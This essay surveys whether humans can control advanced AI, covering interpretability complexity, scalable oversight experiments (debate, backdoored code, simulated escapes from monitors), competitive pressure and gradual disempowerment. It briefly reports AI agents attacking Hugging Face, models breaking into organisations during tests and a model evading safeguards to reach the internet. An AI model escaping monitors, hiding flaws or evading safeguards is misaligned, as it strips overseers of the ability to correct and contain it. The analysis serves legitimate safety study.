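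More responses don't help people who can't tell which one they need. Suppose the manager can't see the outside temperature, only a light that comes on when it is above 7°C. She still has four settings but can distinguish only two situations, each covering four outside temperatures. The room will then take at least four different temperatures instead of two. More buttons wouldn't help the soldier who fires whenever a light comes on, for the same reason. If people get the missing variety from another AI, they have to control that AI too.

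### How hard is it to explain a network?

Even when a computer could answer a question, it might take far too long. Suppose a researcher wants to find the smallest group of neurons, called a circuit, that can produce a network's output for one input without the other neurons. A network of 50 neurons has about 10¹⁵ groups, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 36 years. Each additional neuron doubles the time.

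Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, investigated whether there are shortcuts for multi-layer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network that also forms part of language models. They proved that finding a circuit below a given size is *NP-hard*. If a method could do this in time that grew only as a fixed power of the network's size, it would also give fast solutions to a large family of notoriously difficult problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

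Finding the smallest circuit that matches a network on one input is hard even if the network has few layers, or if the circuit only has to be approximately the smallest, in any of the five senses that Adolfi and colleagues considered. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is also NP-hard. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is probably harder still. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits that look right in experiments turn out to be wrong on other inputs.

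Questions about inputs can be just as difficult. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard such questions are to answer for neural networks and for simpler models. One of the problems is to find the smallest set of facts about an applicant that guarantees a rejection, whatever the other facts are. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

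More modest questions can be easy to answer. A researcher can quickly find neurons that respond to every picture in one set and to none in another. She can also find a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. If she listed the neurons and removed them one at a time from the end, the network would stop working at some point, because the full network works and an empty one doesn't. She can find that point among a million neurons in about 20 checks by repeatedly halving the part of the list where it must be. The resulting circuit needs the neuron whose removal breaks it, but may contain many others that do nothing useful.

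All these hardness results concern the worst case. Companies solve NP-hard scheduling problems every day, because real timetables have regularities that a program can exploit. Trained networks might have such regularities too, since training doesn't choose weights at random. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but say the evidence so far is against it.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give some grounds for optimism about small networks. They developed methods for proving that a circuit agrees with the whole network, within a set tolerance, across a continuous range of inputs. One method involves an NP-complete step that existing programs can often solve efficiently. On a network that reads handwritten digits, an ordinary search that tested only samples took a third of a second, but 19% of the circuits it found agreed with the network across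 the whole range. The search with proofs took about ten minutes, and all the circuits it found agreed across the range. They were slightly larger, averaging 16 neurons instead of 13. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that proof methods are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

People may not need to find the smallest circuit, or a complete one, to control a model. The probe corrected most of a shopping agent's invented actions, although the researchers had found no clear circuit behind those actions. The complexity results are a stronger objection to promises of a complete and provably correct account of a large model than to claims that people can control one.

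### Is advanced AI unexplainable, unpredictable and uncontrollable?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made much broader claims about the limits of control. In an unusually candid survey, he and Mario Brcic also grade Yampolskiy's own claims.

| Claim | Grade in Brcic and Yampolskiy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No method can verify every AI system | Proven | Rice's theorem |
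| Some decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible | Not proven | Treats an explanation as a mathematical proof |
| Nobody can consistently predict a superintelligence's exact actions | Proven, but not rigorously | Depends on the definition of "superhuman" |
| People can't safely control a superior AI and also benefit from it | Proven, but not rigorously | Covers only degenerate cases |

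The claim about explanations is reasonable if an explanation has to be perfect. A complete record of the computation would explain a decision exactly, but it would be far too long to read, and anything shorter would leave something out. But people rarely need a perfect explanation. The woman who was refused a phone contract needed to know what had counted against her and whether it was true.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also warn that an AI that explains itself could make a harmful decision look benevolent, because several simplified explanations usually fit the same decision and the AI could choose among them. They only sketch a proof, and it assumes that the person checking the explanation can't tell the plausible ones apart. Researchers who can experiment on the model, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the question about Dallas, can rule some explanations out.

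Yampolskiy presented his proof of unpredictability in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) and repeated it in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

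At most, this shows that nobody can predict *all* of them. In noughts and crosses, a child can predict a superintelligence's next move if only one move prevents a loss. People can also predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it, as when a beginner expects to lose to a chess program. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can be better than chance. For control, the result often matters more than the steps, but predicting that a machine will achieve its goal doesn't make it safe if the goal is wrong.

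Yampolskiy's argument that AI is uncontrollable relies on the paradox of ordering an AI to disobey. If the AI obeys the order, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to do as it was told, so no AI can carry out every possible order. As Brcic and Yampolskiy point out, the same proof would show that nobody can control another person, or even themselves. Yet employers can still run companies even though their employees can't carry out contradictory orders.

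The paradox also applies only to what Yampolskiy calls *explicit* control, in which the machine takes orders literally. If a passenger tells an automated car to stop, it might stop in the middle of the motorway. Yampolskiy distinguishes three other kinds of control. Under *implicit* control, the car would use common sense and pull over where it is safe. Under *aligned* control, it might work out that the passenger feels ill and drive to a hospital. Under *delegated* control, it would decide for itself what was best for the passenger. Brcic and Yampolskiy say more research is needed on whether people could keep these other kinds of control over advanced AI. People plausibly give up some direct control each time they let a machine interpret their wishes more freely, but no theorem shows that they must lose all meaningful control.

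Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can ever guarantee safety with complete certainty, partly because nobody knows all the laws of the physical world. They think probabilistic guarantees are attainable, but they do not say how high the probability would have to be. They recommend that people stay in the loop and remain able to undo what an AI has done.

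## Can people supervise systems more capable than themselves?

Staying in the loop, as Brcic and Yampolskiy recommend, helps only if people can still judge what the machine is doing. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre argues that nobody could judge what a superintelligence is doing. He directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of powerful technologies. One of his three arguments is about competition between developers. The other two are about the difference in ability between people and the machine, so they would apply even to a single careful developer.

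### A contest with a stronger opponent

Aguirre first argues that control is inherently adversarial. People need control mainly when a system would otherwise do something they don't want. The system may then have a reason to resist, like Russell's robot, which can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off. A superintelligence would be faster, better at strategy and more capable in general than the people opposing it. Aguirre concludes that people would lose, whatever constraints they had started with.

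The argument is weaker if the system has an incentive to let people correct it, as the robot in the off-switch game sometimes does. Nobody knows how to give a large model this incentive reliably, so conflict is a real danger, but human control does not by definition involve conflict.

The initial constraints on a system still matter. A grandmaster who would lose every normal game against a chess program can still beat it if the program starts without its queen. But a chess game is over in a few hours, and its rules don't change. Supervisors have to succeed for as long as the system runs, and it may acquire abilities or access that they didn't plan for. Initial constraints therefore help most if people also limit how long the system runs and what it can access.

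### The slow chief executive

Aguirre's second argument is meant to apply even to a well-meaning system. He imagines a human chief executive whose company runs 50 times as fast as he does. During his 40-hour week, the company goes through 2,000 hours, about a year's work for each employee. If the executive takes five minutes to answer a question, the employee who asked it waits more than four hours.

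Suppose the company makes 100 decisions per hour of its own time that the chief executive would like to know about. That adds up to 200,000 in his working week. If he spends five minutes on each, he can consider 480, or about one in 400. Executives of ordinary companies also see only a small fraction of decisions, but they can usually step in when something starts to go wrong. This chief executive would have only 96 minutes to step in during a crisis that takes two working weeks of company time to develop.

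In *Import AI 435*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) describes how the head of a company could lose control even if his employees are loyal. The company runs so much faster than he does that it would have to stop for weeks whenever he slept, so it finds well-meaning ways to "route around" him. He keeps his title and his right to overrule anyone, but the company makes almost all decisions without waiting for him.

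Aguirre gave another version in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025). He imagines that he runs a thousand times faster than his employer, who asks him to invent a fusion reactor. He wants to do a good job and needs to know whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100. If the employer takes ten minutes to reply, the wait is about a week for him. He says he would probably make many such decisions himself.

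Today's AI agents already cause a mild form of this problem. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes testing Claude Code, an agent that writes software. It asked for his permission before running potentially harmful commands. He often didn't understand its proposed actions or the reasons for them, and he soon got tired of being asked, so he gave it blanket permission for many common commands, even though the agent was not trying to escape his supervision.

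Lee nevertheless thinks that people can keep control, partly because the physical world is slow. An AI may one day design a factory in five minutes, but the factory will still take months or years to build, so its owners lose little by spending a month on the plans. This is a good reply to the part of Aguirre's argument about speed. The slow chief executive could order his company to wait for him before doing anything irreversible. The delay would matter little when building factories but much more when trading shares or stopping a cyberattack, where the action itself takes less than a second.

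Waiting helps much less if the supervisor can't understand the answer. Aguirre asks the reader to imagine being a newly built AI that is loyal to its creator, a potted fern. The fern has left detailed notes and can answer one question a week. Even if the AI waited as long as the fern liked, it would still have to make most of the judgements itself. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer likewise argues, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, that a superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly even if it wanted to obey. If ants could ask people for help, they could presumably ask for sugar, but they couldn't say what they wanted people to do about a new road.

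These comparisons assume a gap as large as the one between a person and a fern. People can read, reason about things they have never seen and ask for explanations, so a machine could tell them much more than anyone can tell an ant. Whether this would be enough depends on how much a supervisor has to understand.

### Is checking easier than doing?

A supervisor doesn't have to be able to do the work. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Finding these numbers reportedly took him three years of Sundays, but anyone who can multiply can check them in a few minutes. If a superintelligence wrote a proof in a language that a computer can check, people could likewise trust the result without trusting the superintelligence.

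Much of the work that people want from AI is hard to check. A doctor can't confirm that a new drug is safe by reading its formula, and may need years of trials. Checking that a long program has no serious flaw may be harder than writing it, because the reviewer has to consider everything the program might do. No calculation can settle whether an economic plan is fair.

A less capable supervisor may still have information that the machine lacks. Lee points out that a chief executive who sees the plans for a factory may realise that she forgot to mention an important requirement. Contractors and local officials may also have private information that affects the design. He therefore expects that, for important decisions, organisations will continue to have someone write a proposal and other people review it before anyone carries it out.

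This is a strong argument for asking people what they want, but a weaker one for relying on them to catch a bad proposal. The chief executive can tell that the factory lacks a loading bay, but she may not notice a fault in a chemical process that only the machine understands. Missing such a fault is safe only if it shows up while someone can still correct it.

### How amateurs govern experts

People also supervise experts whose work they can't check in detail. Patients choose surgeons, elected ministers direct generals, and company boards dismiss chief executives who know the business better than they do. Lee argues that most methods for supervising people will work for AI agents and that some will work better. For example, an employer can't easily give a worker a new set of keys for every task, but it can run a separate copy of an agent for each task, give it only the files it needs, and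 delete the copy if the result is bad.

Lee is right about these advantages. People can also record everything an agent does and give the same model a test thousands of times. However, the method relies heavily on the barriers around each copy, and Lee was writing in 2025, a year before the attack on Hugging Face. He also says he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, so his argument is mainly about agents that are useful and fast but not far more capable than their supervisors.

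Amateurs can supervise experts partly because other experts help them. A patient who doubts her surgeon can ask a second one, who trained elsewhere and may be eager to find a rival's mistakes. Asking a second copy of the same AI model is more like asking the same surgeon again. Surgeons also risk losing their licence, and they change slowly enough for their reputation to remain a useful guide. A developer can replace a model with a new version overnight, and nobody knows whether the threat of punishment would affect a model's behaviour in the same way.

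AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes an analogy by Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of AI. An eight-year-old with no adult allies inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to find adults to run it, but he can't tell a good manager from one who is merely good at pleasing him. In real life, such a child would have guardians, and a court could remove them if they stole from him. Cotra's child is in trouble partly because he lacks this protection, not only because he is eight. The question for AI is whether people can find something to fill the role of the trustworthy adult.

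### Help from other AI systems

Researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Researchers hope people can use AI to improve their supervision as the systems they supervise get better.

The methods differ in what the helpers do. In *self-critique*, a model points out faults in its own answer. In *recursive reward modelling*, developers train models to predict human preferences, then use them to help train more capable models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists both, along with the best-known method, *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides which is right.

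Debate is designed so that the judge doesn't need to check the whole argument. Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,000 steps, far too many for the judge to follow. Each says what it thinks the value was after step 500. If they agree, the mistake must come later; otherwise, it must come earlier. They keep halving the part in dispute, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. If one debater is honest and capable, a false answer is hard to defend.

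Few real arguments divide so neatly, and a debater may be sure that a long argument is wrong but unable to find the faulty step. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues on the conditions under which debate remains reliable in such cases. Debate also needs debaters who really oppose each other, because if both make the same mistake, neither will point it out to the judge.

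Some early experiments were encouraging. Bowman and colleagues gave people exam questions from many subjects, and questions about long texts they didn't have time to read properly, and let them chat with an AI model they knew was unreliable. They did substantially better than either the model alone or people without it. In Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's review, by contrast, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

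Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had no help. A weaker AI judge improved from 48% to 76%. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that debate had a clear advantage over letting the judge answer directly only when the judge lacked information the debaters had. When the judge could see the same material, the results were mixed.

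Hiding the story from the judges is only a substitute for a real difference in ability. The judges could have understood the story if they had read it, whereas a person supervising a superintelligence might have all the information and still not be able to follow it.

Collin Burns and colleagues (2023) took a different approach, in which a weak supervisor trains a stronger model instead of judging its answers one by one. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, including its mistakes. With their best method, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It outperformed its supervisor but did worse than it could have if trained on correct answers. The experiment did not deal with the possibility that concerns Aguirre, which is that the stronger model might have aims of its own.

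### How often does weaker supervision work?

Most of these experiments compare a few models, so they don't show what happens as the gap between supervisor and system grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) by having 14 language models play four games in which one side, the "Guard", supervises and the other, the "Houdini", tries to defeat the supervision.

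They rated each model with Elo scores, which come from chess. A Guard with score G beats a Houdini with score H with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

In every game, each model had one score as a Guard and another as a Houdini. If the Guard's score equals the Houdini's, the Guard wins half the time, and if it is 400 points lower, the Guard wins one game in 11. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then fitted lines to show how skill at each game rose with general ability.

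They also considered a chain of supervision, which they call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted supervisor of the next, and so on. For a system 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability, with the best number of links in the chain, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | Supervisor's task | Estimated success |
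|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find one secret enemy by talking and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer detects a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor keeps an AI from escaping in a role-play about a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest score in the table, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. In the other games, random play would almost never win, so even a 10% success rate reflects some skill.

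These low rates don't show that supervision would fail nine times out of ten in practice. The models' general scores ranged only from 1,103 to 1,377, so no pair was 400 points apart, and the estimates assume that the lines continue beyond the data. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest Guards. Stronger models were better at producing flaws that worked, but not at hiding them. In Wargames, another AI decided the outcome of a simulated escape, which is very different from a real one. On the other hand, the Houdinis misbehaved only because they were instructed to, and the models date from early 2025 or before. A current system with aims of its own might be a harder opponent.

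The most useful results show which kinds of supervision improve as models become more capable. Greater general ability helped the Guards more than the Houdinis in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, but helped the Houdinis more in Backdoor Code. In most of the debates, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight in which the supervisor starts with an advantage and gains more from greater ability than its opponent does.

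A chain of supervisors helps only if the game gives each supervisor an advantage. Without one, adding links lowers the chance of success. Suppose a supervisor has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds a point to either side's score. If it directly supervises a system 800 points more capable, it is 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. With two links, each supervisor faces a system 400 points more capable, which cancels its advantage, so each link succeeds 50% of the time and the chain 25%. With four links, each succeeds 76% of the time and the chain 33%. With eight, each succeeds 85% of the time but the chain only 27%, because every link has to succeed.

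Repetition has the same effect over time. If a developer has a 90% chance of successfully supervising each new generation of AI, the chance that it has never failed drops below half after seven generations. At 99%, this takes 69 generations. Engels and colleagues contrast such figures with the standards for other dangerous technologies. The American limit for nuclear reactors, for example, is less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation.

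Newer work tries to provide a guarantee instead of an average. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* combines methods that make an agent act cautiously with "conformal" methods, which use cases with known results to decide how cautious it should be. The supervisor might adjust a threshold until the agent makes a harmful choice in fewer than 1% of these cases. Such guarantees generally assume that future cases will resemble the earlier ones, which is reasonable for an agent that sorts invoices every day but much less so for a system doing things nobody has done before.

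Supervisors can evidently fail even when they are at least as capable as the systems they supervise, which is another reason for caution. In AuditBench, an AI investigator often missed the behaviours planted in the models it was investigating, although it was probably more capable than those models.

### Trust instead of control

People who can't supervise a superintelligence might still be safe if it has good values. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Aguirre distinguishes a system that is safe from one that is under control. Parents try hard to keep their children safe, but the children don't control them. Employees may disagree with their chief executive about almost everything and still do as she says. Aguirre thinks people will probably need alignment to survive a true superintelligence, because controlling one would be like "a fern controlling General Motors".

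A system with good values might meet the tracking condition, since it would respond to the relevant human reasons. But it would fail Aguirre's test of meaningful control if nobody could understand or overrule it. It would also fail the tracing condition unless someone still understood what it could do and accepted responsibility for it.

Aguirre doesn't find this alternative very reassuring. People disagree about what is good, and voting theorists have proved that no method of combining individual preferences meets every reasonable requirement. A machine "aligned with humanity" would have to settle such disagreements. If it settled them badly, people who had given up control could not correct it.

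People would also need good evidence that the machine's values are what they seem. Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure* illustrates the difficulty with the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while his sport was cracking down on drugs but was using them and hiding it very well. Real and faked good behaviour can look the same to an observer. The essay also describes a "King Lear problem", in which the way others behave while you have power over them may not show how they will behave once they have power over you. Shakespeare's Lear divided his kingdom between two daughters who had flattered him, and they then turned against him.

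Trust can't simply replace verification, but it may require less verification than control does. A patient can't supervise her surgeon while she is under anaesthetic, but she can check his qualifications and results beforehand. Developers could likewise take their time examining a system's values before they let it work quickly. Interpretability tools would be especially useful for this because they might help show whether a system has good motives or only behaves as if it does, but the existing tools aren't reliable enough. Developers would also have to repeat the examination whenever the system changed.

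People could give a system more freedom in stages, as an airline does with a new pilot, and take it back if something goes wrong. This is a sensible way to build trust as long as they can still take that freedom back. But it doesn't test how the system would behave in the last stage, when they no longer can. The safest course would be to put off that stage, even if the system has behaved perfectly so far.

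Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that handing over decisions doesn't by itself deprive people of power. They may keep the right to make the final decision, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The slow chief executive would be in a much better position if he spent his week choosing which decisions his company could make without him and could still close a department that broke the rules. He would need reliable reports to know whether a department had broken them, so he would still depend on the quality of his supervision, though for far fewer decisions.

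### Is control always good?

In *A new control problem?* (2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm questions the assumption that more control over AI is always better. He observes that many philosophers consider self-control a virtue, but that it is wrong for one person to want complete control over another. He argues that the more a robot resembles a human being, the more problematic it becomes to want to control it fully, at least because of what this symbolises. A household robot that has a human face and obeys every order may look uncomfortably like a slave, even if it feels nothing.

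By contrast, control over some machines might count as a form of self-control. A person who controls her prosthetic robotic arm is controlling her own movements, and people wouldn't think better of her for letting it move more independently. Nyholm's "new control problem" is to work out when complete control over robots and AI is clearly good.

The symbolic objection gives engineers a reason not to make machines look or act more human than they need to. It is a weak objection to an off switch for software that runs a power station. It would be much more serious if an AI system had feelings or interests, because control could then wrong the system. Developers who thought this likely would have a reason not to build such a system, since they might have to choose between mistreating it and releasing something they couldn't stop. If they built it anyway, its interests would limit how they could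 treat it, but they wouldn't have to give up all control. People have interests too, and the law still stops them from doing serious harm without directing the rest of their lives.

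## Will controls survive competition and cost?

Even when people can control a machine and have good reason to, control takes time and money. Whoever pays for it may decide it is too expensive, or lose business to a competitor that does without it. The cost also tends to rise as a technology spreads.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology. Early on, people can still change a technology easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

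Leaded petrol is an example. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. Some doctors warned at once that it could poison people, but they couldn't prove that the small amounts in exhaust fumes did harm. By the time the evidence was strong, about half a century later, refineries and carmakers had built their products around leaded fuel. The United States did not completely ban it for road vehicles until 1996.

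*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why the two halves of the dilemma are hard to separate. A technology's effects become visible only as people use it widely and build it into their economy and institutions, which also makes it hard to change.

Since nobody can foresee all of a technology's effects, Collingridge wanted people to prefer decisions they could correct later. He called this corrigibility, the word AI researchers now use for a machine's acceptance of correction. Genus and Stirling point out that he also recommended keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes. Many small units, for example, leave people with more options than a few huge ones that depend on expensive, specialised infrastructure.

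A hospital that buys a program to read scans could follow this advice by having its radiologists read some scans without the program and by signing a contract it can leave after a year. Both precautions cost money, so a hospital that skips them can read more scans on the same budget.

### Why rivals might remove the human

Aguirre's third argument against human control is about this kind of pressure. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create*, a summary of his paper, lists races between developers, economic pressure to delegate decisions, and the possibility that AI systems will spread on their own. A company that waits for a person to approve each decision is slower than one that doesn't. If customers and investors reward speed, the slower company may have to drop that approval even if its managers would rather keep it.

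Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each choose whether to keep people in their decisions, and earn the following profits (the first company's profit comes first):

| | Second company keeps people | Second company removes them |
|---|---|---|
| **First company keeps people** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **First company removes them** | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

The first company earns more by removing people, whether the second keeps them (14 instead of 10) or removes them (7 instead of 4). The second company is in the same position, so both remove people and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept them. Promises don't help, because each company earns more by breaking its promise. A fine of 5 for removing people would help, because removing them would then earn a company 9 instead of 10 if the other kept them, or 2 instead of 4 if the other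 removed them.

Aguirre thinks companies racing to build superintelligence overestimate the value of winning, because he expects the winner to soon lose control of what it built. If being the only company to remove people earned 6 rather than 14, each company would keep them as long as it was confident that the other would too. Promises to keep people could then work, provided each company could check on the other.

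Some controls can survive competition. It favours a human check that pays for itself, such as a radiologist whose corrections prevent expensive lawsuits. Airlines compete fiercely on price but can't save money by flying with one pilot, because regulators require two. The controls most at risk are those that no law requires and whose benefits come late or go to someone other than the company that pays for them.

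### Who still reads the code?

Code review is a control of this kind. When a programmer proposes a change to a company's software, a colleague normally reads it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of completed changes per engineer.

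They roughly reached the target in the tenth month. By then the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored. The number of changes had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

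Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of changes, down from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

The company saw no obvious fall in quality. The rate at which developers reverted (undid) earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly, which suggests that the missing human reviews had not been preventing many faults that developers quickly notice and undo. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that the revert rate does not capture many defects, or code that will be hard to maintain.

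A small effect would also be hard to see. Suppose developers revert 3% of the changes that a person has reviewed and 4% of the others. If human review falls from 89% to 68% of changes, the overall revert rate rises only from 3.11% to 3.32%. Developers also have to notice a fault before they revert the change, which may be less likely when fewer people have read the code.

The flat rate may weaken human review further, whether or not the reviews were useful. Managers can see how long changes wait for a reviewer, but their usual figures don't measure the benefit of the review.

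This was one company, and an unusually enthusiastic user of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a more mixed picture of open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few heavy users may account for it. The rate fell below 30% for contributors the researchers call "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any use of AI, so AI can't explain the whole difference between them and other contributors.

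### Losing influence without a failure

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose its influence through many small decisions to replace people with AI, even if no AI system ever rebelled.

The argument starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people largely because they need people. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work. A general strike would ruin it, so it has to listen to workers. If AI did most of the work and the government got 80% of its revenue from AI companies' profits, it could ignore a strike much more easily.

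Losing control in one area makes it harder to resist losing it in another. People might want the government to protect their jobs, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could lobby against this and use AI to win over the public. At each step, handing a task to a machine brings some advantage, so whoever refuses falls behind. This could happen even if every AI system involved did exactly what its owner wanted.

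AI Impacts records the objection that people don't generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at its task, even if it makes many decisions for them. This has been true so far, but a company with excellent accounting software still needs workers, managers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a time when companies need hardly any people.

Another objection is that AI systems that really served people would help them avoid the trap. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, considers this a good objection but replies that it depends on how hard it is for people to coordinate. If it is very hard, they might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". For example, a perfectly honest adviser could tell the two companies in the table that they would be better off if they both kept people, but each would still earn more by removing them.

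People might also live comfortably on property and investments, as many retirees do, but retirees rely on a state that has reasons to protect their property. Those reasons might weaken if the state no longer needed its citizens. Some people argue that a loss of relative power needn't be bad, since aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution and most people eventually lived better. But that influence passed to other human beings, who also needed food, clean air and the protection of the law.

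The argument describes real incentives, but it doesn't show how quickly they would take effect or that people couldn't reverse the result. Collingridge would advise preserving the means of reversing it while this is still easy, for example by keeping enough trained people to run essential services without AI. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

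### Anthropic drops its promise

The conduct of AI companies in 2026 shows how strong competitive pressure can be. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to stop training a model that reached certain capabilities unless it had adequate safeguards. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Ulysses.

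In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause dangerous AI development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced the fixed trigger with more flexible responses. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's explanation that if one developer paused and the others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

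That may be correct, but every developer can use the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. The decision is strong evidence for the competitive objection, because it came from a company that says it was founded to make AI safe.

### The pauses and the accord

Yet within months both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests. In August it announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without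 permission.

So competition doesn't make pausing impossible. But these pauses were short, and they came after incidents that had made the danger obvious and embarrassing.

On 12 September, Amodei proposed a more deliberate slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, developers to coordinate their pace, and governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Four days later, ABC News warned in the full title of *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that putting the agreement into practice is harder.

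On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it lacks the fine that would change the choice in the table. It could still help if the auditors' findings showed each company whether the others were keeping their promises.

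### A delay without an incident

According to Lotz, on 30 November Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model until at least January, although no incident had forced it to. The competitive objection makes this delay surprising. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to work on safeguards, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, which will recover some of the lost time.

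The delay is at least six weeks, which would use up half of a three-month lead. Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an anonymous and hostile article, points out that Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a fuller Chinese version of the UA.News article, reports that Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose 16% on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors approved, because on the same day a broker recommended the shares and the company joined a major stock index.

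Competition can also spread good practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei on how Anthropic encourages this. Amodei says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes the method but objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race by competing to build superintelligence.

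After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors, and to give people time to study each model. If every generation depended on help from the one before, a 14-day wait would still allow about 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. The 14-day wait is therefore a small burden on Anthropic now, but it would not protect people much if AI research became extremely fast.

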